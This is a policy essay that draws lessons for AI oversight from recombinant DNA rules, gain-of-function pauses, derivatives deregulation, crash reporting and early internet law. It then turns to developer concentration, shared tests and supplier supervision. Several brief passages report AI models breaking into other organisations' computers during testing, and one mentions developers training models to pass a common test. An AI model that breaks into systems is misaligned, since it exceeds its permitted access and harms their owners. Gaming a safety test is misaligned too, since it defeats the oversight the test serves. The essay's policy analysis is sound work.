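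In July 1974, an American group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments. The group worried that the research could make a harmless microbe resistant to antibiotics, or able to produce toxins or cause cancer. The request had no legal force, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that the moratorium was "universally observed". They had helped to organise it, so they aren't neutral judges. Still, waiting was a modest sacrifice, because few laboratories could do the experiments and a conference was due within months.

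The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, including 21 journalists, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The participants debated a draft statement section by section, voted by show of hands, and overwhelmingly agreed that most of the research could go ahead with suitable precautions. The moratorium had lasted about seven months.

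In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based largely on those discussions. They prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory containment. Some work also had to use microbes that were unlikely to spread to people. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) explains that the guidelines at first applied only to research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies then agreed to require the same of researchers they funded. Private companies didn't have to comply, but most chose to.

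Checks on compliance were mostly local. Each institution had a biosafety committee, with a fifth of its members from outside, and NIH could cut off funding for violations. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, a 1981 study for Congress, found only three known violations, none of which had threatened anyone's health. It noted that the low number might mean the system was working or that other violations were going undetected.

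Companies faced no penalty for breaking the voluntary rules. From September 1979 an NIH advisory committee reviewed their plans for large-scale production, but it had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee was giving companies its approval without having any power over them. The committee had voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favour of compulsory rules, but the health secretary kept the voluntary scheme.

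Companies did have some reasons to comply. A court might treat the guidelines as the standard of care in a negligence case, and Congress might pass a law if companies misbehaved. The Office of Technology Assessment worried that these reasons would matter less to newcomers, who hadn't lived through the original scare and might take shortcuts to catch up. The same could be true of AI developers that enter the field late.

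Some cities filled the gap with their own rules. In the summer of 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a board of residents, which recommended going beyond the NIH guidelines. Local rules could bind private companies. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) counts ninety communities around Boston that had adopted such rules by 2024. When a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in 1982, the company's president had to sample the sewers and answer city officials' questions.

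Scheffler argues that these rules helped the industry because companies and their investors knew what a city would allow before they built there. Greater Boston did become the world's densest biotechnology cluster, but it also had Harvard and MIT, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978, but none reached the floor of either house. Meanwhile, NIH relaxed its guidelines. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many studies that used a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which was used in about 80% of recombinant DNA studies. It exempted work with the strain in July 1981. In February 1982 its advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the remaining rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools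 taught some of them.

### Was the alarm a mistake?

Berg and Singer conclude that the scientists who had seen no risk at all were right. Researchers had done millions of experiments over 20 years without any documented harm to public health. But the precautions delayed some American research. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that two European groups got about a year's head start on cloning the hepatitis B virus while the American guidelines prohibited it.

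Some scientists had objected from the beginning. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that at an earlier Asilomar meeting, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety measures would slow cancer research, and said "it behooves us to accept some risk". Even Berg later had doubts. In March 1977, he told a television interviewer that he didn't know what he would do if he had to make his decision again, according to Distillations.

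The pause may have been justified even though the outcome was harmless. If a technology has a 5% chance of being disastrous, a pause will look unnecessary afterwards 19 times out of 20. The participants at Asilomar had little data and delayed some experiments by a few months while they worked out precautions, which seems reasonable by the option-value argument for waiting. The strictness of the guidelines after 1978 is harder to defend, because NIH had by then concluded that the original version was too restrictive, yet took three more years to exempt the most common experiments.

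Other critics think Asilomar was too narrow. The organisers left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and the activist group Science for the People complained that the public had no part in the decision. Self-regulation was also partly a way to avoid stricter rules. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg admitting that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

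In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later controversies. In 1975 the scientists had raised the alarm themselves and settled on a plan before an entrenched opposition developed. Later disputes often involved commercial interests and deep moral disagreements. AI today more closely resembles those disputes, since its developers have billions of dollars at stake.

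### Gain-of-function research

In October 2014, after several safety lapses at government laboratories, the U.S. government again used federal funding as a means of control. It stopped releasing new money for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause covered experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious through the air. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

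The pause was only partly mandatory. The government stopped ongoing work under contracts but only asked scientists with existing grants, and those funded from other sources, to pause voluntarily (U.S. Government, 2014). NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected, and Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* gives the eventual number as 21.

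Officials expected to write a new policy in less than a year, but took 38 months. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause that December, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a framework for reviewing risky proposals individually. Only three projects had gone through that review when HHS published its tally. This may be because few proposals were dangerous enough to qualify, or because funding agencies referred too few of them. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the framework for giving agencies no clear standard for deciding which proposals to refer.

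In May 2025, President Trump ordered a second pause, to last until officials had written a stricter policy. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reports a deadline of 120 days. The policy came out on July 20, 2026, 441 days after the order. It replaced a broader oversight policy from 2024, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

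The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research and creates a national board to review borderline proposals. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls under the rules, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which they say it doesn't. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

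Institutions that take federal money must also report privately funded work of this kind every year. But the policy only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research would take legislation. American rules on risky biology had much the same gap when the first NIH guidelines came out fifty years ago.

Critics object to the policy's breadth. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which fears that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation worry that the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Nobody can say whether the first pause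 prevented an accident, because serious laboratory accidents are so rare that about 20 projects would likely have gone three years without one anyway.

### Over-the-counter derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Two parties arrange an over-the-counter derivative privately instead of trading it on an exchange. In a paper published on May 7, 1998, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), then chaired by Brooksley Born, asked whether these contracts needed stricter rules but didn't propose any.

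The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected the same day. They feared that merely raising the question would cast doubt on whether existing contracts were legally valid. In September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed while holding derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion, and 14 financial firms put up $3.6 billion to rescue it. In October Congress nonetheless barred the CFTC from making new rules on these contracts for about six months.

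The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 then exempted most over-the-counter derivatives between large institutions from most regulation, and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them. The stopgap, a temporary ban on regulation, had led to an exemption with no end date. Most of these contracts were left without rules that anyone could check compliance with.

Regulators also had no central record of who owed what to whom. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some people estimated that firms that had sold insurance against its default would have to pay out as much as $400 billion. After the sellers offset what they owed one another, the total payout was about $5 billion. Officials and investors did not know this during some of the worst weeks of the crisis.

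The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 act "a key turning point" on the way to the financial crisis. Its best evidence is the insurer AIG, which had sold protection on mortgage bonds without setting aside enough money to pay claims. The government committed about $182 billion to save it. If rules had required capital or collateral, AIG would probably have sold less protection, or at least been better able to pay.

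However, three dissenting commissioners denied that too little regulation had caused the crisis, and pointed to housing bubbles in countries with different rules. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, got into trouble through ordinary mortgages. AIG also lost billions by lending out securities, and its federal supervisor did little to restrain it. The market for credit default swaps, the kind of derivative that ruined AIG, was very small in 1998, so the CFTC might have written rules that covered other derivatives but not these.

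The act therefore seems to explain much about how losses spread through AIG and why officials knew so little, but not why Americans borrowed too much to buy houses, or at least not much of it. Its worst feature may have been that it was hard to reverse. The face value of credit default swaps reached roughly $60 trillion by the end of 2007, and the CFTC had little power to respond. Congress did not replace the hands-off approach until July 2010, and the first rules requiring such trades to be settled through central clearing houses took effect in 2013.

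### Crash reports for automated driving

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had no standard for how well an automated system must drive. That month it ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes in which such a system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covered both self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which need an attentive human. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and NHTSA could fine those that failed to report on time.

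The first results came out a year later and covered about ten months. Companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 crashes involving self-driving systems, 62 of them in cars run by Waymo.

These figures were easy to misread. Many Teslas automatically send crash data to the company, while some other carmakers learn of a crash only if a customer complains, so a company with better monitoring could look more dangerous. The order also didn't require companies to report miles driven. If one company has 60 crashes over 20 million miles and another has 10 over one million, the second has the higher crash rate, but the published counts would make the first look worse. Some crashes appeared more than once, and companies could withhold details as confidential.

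Even so, the reports gave investigators somewhere to start, and investigators had other ways to check what companies told them. In October 2023, a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, but video showed it. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report. It also lost its California permit to operate without drivers, which probably hurt it more.

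NHTSA amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The last amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and it no longer required them to report some less serious ones involving driver assistance. Carmakers had complained about the burden, while safety advocates feared that the changes would hide problems. The original order was due to last three years, but NHTSA kept renewing it. A stopgap like this can last a long time without being very restrictive, because a company that reports its crashes can keep selling cars.

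### The early commercial internet

The internet of the 1990s is the best example for people who oppose early regulation. In February 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In July 1997 the Clinton administration announced that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid "undue restrictions" on electronic commerce. In October 1998 Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years. These measures mostly restrained governments and courts rather than companies.

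The benefits were large, because people could start a search engine, a shop or an encyclopedia without asking permission, and billions of people now use the results. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that forgiving American laws on liability, copyright and privacy help explain why the largest internet companies grew up in the US and not in Europe or Asia. The laws are only part of the explanation, since the US also had more venture capital and a large market with one main language. But there is direct evidence that stricter rules would have been costly. The economists Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker (2011) found that European privacy rules made online advertisements about 65% less effective at persuading people to buy, and advertising paid for much of the free internet.

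The internet was always partly regulated. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could sue a company that broke its own privacy promises, much as California is now suing OpenAI partly over its public statements. Congress also passed a law on children's data in 1998. In May 2000 the FTC reported that only 20% of randomly sampled commercial websites that collected personal information fully met its privacy principles. It asked Congress for a general privacy law, which Congress still hadn't passed 25 years later.

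By then, many companies depended on collecting personal data and had good reason to lobby against restrictions. As a result, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to it. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy settlement.

The internet is therefore a good argument against requiring companies to get a licence before they try something new, but it does little to justify inaction once a regulator has found a specific problem. A website that turned out badly could close, and most of its users would be no worse off. But a leak of someone's medical history can't be undone, and a market built on personal data gets harder to change each year it is profitable.

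### Comparing the cases

| Case | The feared or actual harm | Who was bound | How officials checked | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Possibly irreversible | Researchers by choice, then those with federal money | Local committees, threat of losing funds | Conference ended the moratorium; NIH relaxed the guidelines |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Possibly irreversible | About 20 funded projects | Funding agencies | New policy after 38 months |
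| Derivatives | Slow and costly to repair | Mainly the regulators | No central records | New law after the crisis |
| Automated driving | Permanent for victims, limited in each crash | More than 100 companies | Police reports, video, fines | Three-year term, since renewed |
| Early internet | Mostly gradual, some irreversible | Mainly governments | FTC lawsuits over false promises | Tax ban became permanent; later laws added limits |

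End dates were a poor guide to how long the arrangements lasted. The three-year ban on internet taxes became permanent in 2016, after several extensions. Both gain-of-function pauses were to end only when officials finished a new policy, and both times officials missed their target date badly. The NIH guidelines had no expiry date, but from 1978 they included a procedure for changing them. NIH published each proposed change at least 30 days before its committee debated it in public, and used this procedure to relax the rules as evidence accumulated. An interim rule probably needs both a date that forces a decision and officials who can amend it sooner, because a date alone can lead to automatic renewal.

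Restraint was easier in biology because there were few actors and they depended on public money. Only a handful of companies lead in AI, which should also make an agreement easier to organise. But they rely mainly on investors and customers, so a threat to withdraw research grants would hardly affect them. The government would need a statute or some other leverage, such as public contracts.

Checking was easiest where outsiders could see the harm. A crash leaves damaged cars and often a police report, while an improper experiment may leave no trace outside the laboratory. AI incidents can be of either kind. Hugging Face noticed its break-in, but some of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice theirs. A duty to report AI incidents would therefore work less well than NHTSA's order unless someone could also inspect developers' records.

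The derivatives case is probably the clearest example of a cheap precaution that nobody took. Banks already kept records of their contracts, so requiring them to report these to a central register would have cost little and wouldn't have stopped any trades. Congress could have repealed the requirement if the data had shown nothing worrying. Instead, it limited regulators' powers before they knew how large the market would become.

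### The cases people forget

Famous cases are an unreliable guide to how often stopgaps work because they are a selected sample. People remember Asilomar because scientists took the unusual step of stopping their own work, and the derivatives decision because a financial crisis followed. Nobody notices a disaster that a pause prevented, or a useful drug that was never invented because a rule discouraged the work. People also choose examples to suit their argument, so supporters of regulation tend to cite derivatives and opponents tend to cite the internet.

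In January 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to volunteer safety information about nanoscale materials, whose tiny particles can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. About 30 companies took part in the programme's basic version. A year after it began, the agency estimated that about 90% of the different nanoscale materials likely to be on the market had gone unreported.

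## How oversight and developer diversity affect each other

Compulsory reporting is the obvious remedy when companies leave about 90% of a market's products unreported, as with nanoscale materials. In AI, though, compulsory rules might also drive some developers out of the market or make the remaining ones more alike, and either would weaken the protection that having several developers provides.

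### Whether rules leave fewer developers

Much of the cost of obeying a rule doesn't depend on a company's size. A developer needs roughly the same lawyers, test reports and records whether it has a million customers or a hundred million. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 10% of a company's revenue if it brings in $100 million, but 0.1% if it brings in $10 billion. The smaller company might give up or sell itself to the larger one.

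Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies collect and share personal data, provides some evidence on how rules affect concentration. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. The study covered 27,303 sites, drawn from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the US, Canada and the world. Software visited each site's home page through a French internet connection and recorded which vendors the page contacted. The first scan took place just before the law became enforceable on May 25, 2018, and 13 more followed by early December.

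Within a week, websites cut their average number of vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, and they mostly kept the largest ones. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by summing the squares of the vendors' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal companies score 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of the five grew to 35% each and the others shrank to 10%, the score would rise to 2,750. In the week after the deadline, the score for all vendors rose 17%, from 146 to 171. It rose 25% among advertising vendors and fell 6% among vendors that Google or Facebook didn't own.

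The effect had mostly faded by December, when the number of vendors and overall concentration were back to their old levels, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues had no control group, because the law could affect even American websites if they had European visitors. Websites had also been adding vendors for years, so the December figures are less reliable than those for the first week. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and a strictly enforced law might have had a more lasting effect.

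The study is weaker evidence about fixed costs than it might seem, because it measured which vendors websites chose, not how many vendors went out of business. Websites may have dropped small vendors because using them seemed legally risky. The same could happen with AI. If a hospital can be fined for using an unsafe model, it will probably buy from a developer its lawyers recognize. More hospitals would then depend on one developer, even though the number of developers stayed the same.

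How a law sets fines may matter too. Websites with few European visitors cut more vendors than sites with many. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because GDPR fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue, however little of it comes from Europe. The AI Act also bases fines on worldwide turnover, so a foreign developer with few European customers might stop serving them.

Lawmakers usually deal with fixed compliance costs by exempting small companies. New York's RAISE Act, for example, covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A $10 million compliance bill would be less than 2% of such a developer's revenue and far less than the cost of training a frontier model, so compliance costs probably won't decide who competes at the frontier. Cecchetti and colleagues attribute the small number of AI providers to the cost of developing and maintaining the systems.

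But a company just below a threshold might avoid growing past it. British financial regulators call this "cliff-edge risk" in the Bank of England's *Appendix 6* (2023), a cost-benefit analysis of new rules for banks' suppliers. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, since a developer with hardly any sales can still publish a dangerous model. A threshold based on capability would cover that developer but might also require tests it couldn't afford. A government could avoid this by paying for them.

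### Whether rules make developers more alike

In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, proposed letting banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. Most of these models estimated value at risk, the loss a bank should exceed only rarely, such as 1% of the time. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001), in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, warned that the proposal could make crises worse, because banks with similar models would react to trouble in the same way.

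Suppose a rule limits a bank's value at risk to £10 million, and the bank's model estimates value at risk at 10% of the assets it holds. The bank can then hold £100 million of assets. If prices become less stable and the model raises its estimate to 12.5%, the bank can hold only £80 million, so it has to sell £20 million. One such sale has little effect on prices. But if 50 such banks use the same model, they all have to sell at once, for a total of £1 billion. This pushes prices down, which raises the estimates and forces more sales.

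The rule also restrains bolder investors, who would normally buy when others are selling. In simulations that Daníelsson and colleagues cite, markets under value-at-risk rules reacted more strongly and for longer to shocks, and could collapse when unregulated markets would not.

Daníelsson and colleagues' historical examples are less direct evidence against rules. In October 1998, the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days because many investors had borrowed yen to buy dollars and rushed to undo the same trade. The episode shows that similarity can be dangerous, but not that rules cause the similarity, since no regulator had told the investors to make the trade. Daníelsson and colleagues also say they object to this way of measuring risk rather than to regulation itself.

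The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argues that the Federal Reserve's regulation exposes the whole banking system to blind spots in the Fed's own risk models. The institute is hostile to much financial regulation, but its argument would apply to any test that every AI developer had to pass, because a danger the test missed could go undetected in every developer's models.

Whether a common test is worse than separate ones depends on the harm. Suppose five developers have each trained a dangerous model, and each test has a 20% chance of missing the danger. The developers' own tests fail independently, while the common test either catches all five models or misses all five.

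| What each model must pass | At least one is released | All five are released |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer's own test | 67% | 0.03% |
| A common test | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 13% | 0.006% |

As with the unilateralist's curse, having developers share one test is safer if one unsafe release is enough to cause a disaster, but not if hospitals need at least one sound model to fall back on. Requiring models to pass both tests works best in either case, but it delays more safe models. If each test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, the two together flag 19%. The numbers are invented, and they make separate tests look better than they would be, because real tests wouldn't be independent.

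Developers might also become more alike by training their models to pass the common test, or by copying the safety method that first satisfied the regulator. Regulators could reduce this by keeping some tests secret, changing them often, and requiring results rather than particular methods. Daníelsson and colleagues similarly argue that banks' reports to a regulator can help it prevent a crisis, but that banks may act even more alike if the regulator publishes the combined information.

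So far, rules can't explain much of the similarity among AI models. Kim, Garg and colleagues published their study of more than 350 models in 2025, before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models and before California's law took effect.

### Whether more developers are harder to oversee

Each additional developer means more work for inspectors. If the 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit divided their time equally among five developers, each developer would get the time of about seven people, compared with fewer than two if there were 20 developers.

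A government can't easily inspect AI developers abroad, even if it hires more inspectors. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that most AI providers are outside the EU and none is a financial institution, so the EU authorities responsible for financial stability can't regulate them. They also warn that decentralised models, such as open-source ones, might reduce concentration but evade oversight.

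Having several developers lets a regulator compare them. The economist Andrei Shleifer showed in 1985 how a regulator could use similar companies' costs to judge what each company's costs should be. In England and Wales, the competition authority reviews mergers between large water companies partly because a merger could leave the water regulator with one less useful comparison.

The same approach could work for AI safety. If four developers notice within a day that their agents have broken into another company's computers, a fifth that takes three months can't easily argue that faster detection is impossible. If there were only one developer, the regulator would have to rely much more on that company's own account of what was feasible.

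Comparing developers does little to reveal a fault they all share. It also requires developers to measure things the same way, which is another reason for some common tests. The first few developers probably provide most of the benefit of comparison, while each later one still needs inspecting. Oversight may therefore be easiest with a handful of developers, which is roughly how many lead the field now. The many developers a few months behind them are harder to oversee.

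### Mapping common suppliers

Some measures would directly address weaknesses that developers share. The simplest is to identify the suppliers they have in common. A bank can manage its own suppliers, but according to the Bank of England analysis, it can't manage the risk that arises when many other banks independently choose the same ones.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. Supervisors used these registers to identify critical suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that they named 19 in November 2025, including cloud, data centre and network companies.

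AI developers could keep a similar register of their cloud companies, data contractors, evaluators, and any other developers' models whose outputs they train on. This would require little beyond paperwork, but regulators would have to keep the combined registers secret because they would show attackers where one break-in could do the most damage. The financial sector has tried such registers, but there seems to be no equivalent for AI developers.

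### Using more than one evaluator

A second evaluator with different methods might catch a danger that the first missed, but it would roughly double the cost of testing. It would also be one more company that has access to unreleased models and could leak them. France has long required many large companies to hire two auditing firms, but it isn't clear that this makes their accounts any better.

*Scaling Sameness*, by Australia's Gradient Institute, recommends combining human review, rule-based checks and AI judges with different training histories. It also suggests treating unanimity among AI systems on an ambiguous question as a possible warning sign. The researchers accept that more diversity may reduce consistency and efficiency.

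AI companies have partly tried this. Irregular, METR and the UK's AISI have all examined Anthropic's models or safety practices. But the three organizations mostly look at different things, so they do little to check one another's work.

### Testing for joint failure

A regulator could give every leading developer's models the same tasks and count how often they all fail the same one, as Chen did with mathematics problems. Computing costs would be modest for exam questions. Tests of dangerous abilities would cost more because they need secure facilities and experts to judge the results. Measuring very rare failures would take tens of thousands of tasks.

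Bank supervisors already run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with an imagined crisis. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that traditional stress tests, which rely on data about what banks owe each other, don't capture a flaw in an AI model that many banks use. No government seems to have published a figure for how often different AI systems fail severely together.

Publishing the results could also give developers a reason to build models that differ from their competitors'. A hospital could choose as its backup the model that shared the fewest mistakes with its main one. An unusual model would then be worth buying even if it wasn't the best overall, as long as it was good enough to use.

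### Supervising critical suppliers

When many companies depend on one supplier, inspecting that supplier can protect all of them. In 2021, a Bank of England committee concluded that reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight. The rules took effect in January 2025, but oversight didn't begin until July 2026, when the Treasury designated the first four suppliers, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). In November the Treasury added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

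British regulators estimated in 2023 that compliance would cost each supplier £660,000 to £930,000 at first and about £500,000 a year after that. An outside review, if regulators ordered one, would cost another £1.1 million. These estimates draw partly on a survey with only 12 usable responses. The regulators are still deciding how to charge suppliers for the cost of overseeing them, and are taking comments until January 19, 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

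The benefits are even less certain. The regulators estimated that a major disruption would cost £947 million. They took the average cost of three past incidents at British banks, none of which was caused by an outside supplier, and multiplied it by five to represent five banks sharing a supplier. On that basis, they expected a net benefit of between £5 million and £62 million a year. The scheme is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents failures.

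It also covers only part of the risk from AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon train their own models, but none of the nine designated suppliers is a specialist AI developer or evaluator. The FCA says oversight is limited to the resilience of the services that suppliers provide to UK financial firms. This could help prevent an outage, but it probably wouldn't stop a model that is working normally from giving 50 banks the same bad advice.

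Governments could extend this kind of supervision to AI evaluators. An inspector who checked the internet connections on Irregular's test machines might have prevented break-ins by three developers' models. However, a cost of £500,000 a year, which is trivial for Amazon, could ruin a small testing company. If the cost drove small evaluators out, developers would depend even more on the few that remained.

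Designation might also look like a seal of approval, which British regulators call a "halo effect". They proposed banning suppliers from presenting designation as an endorsement, but cautious customers might still treat it as one.
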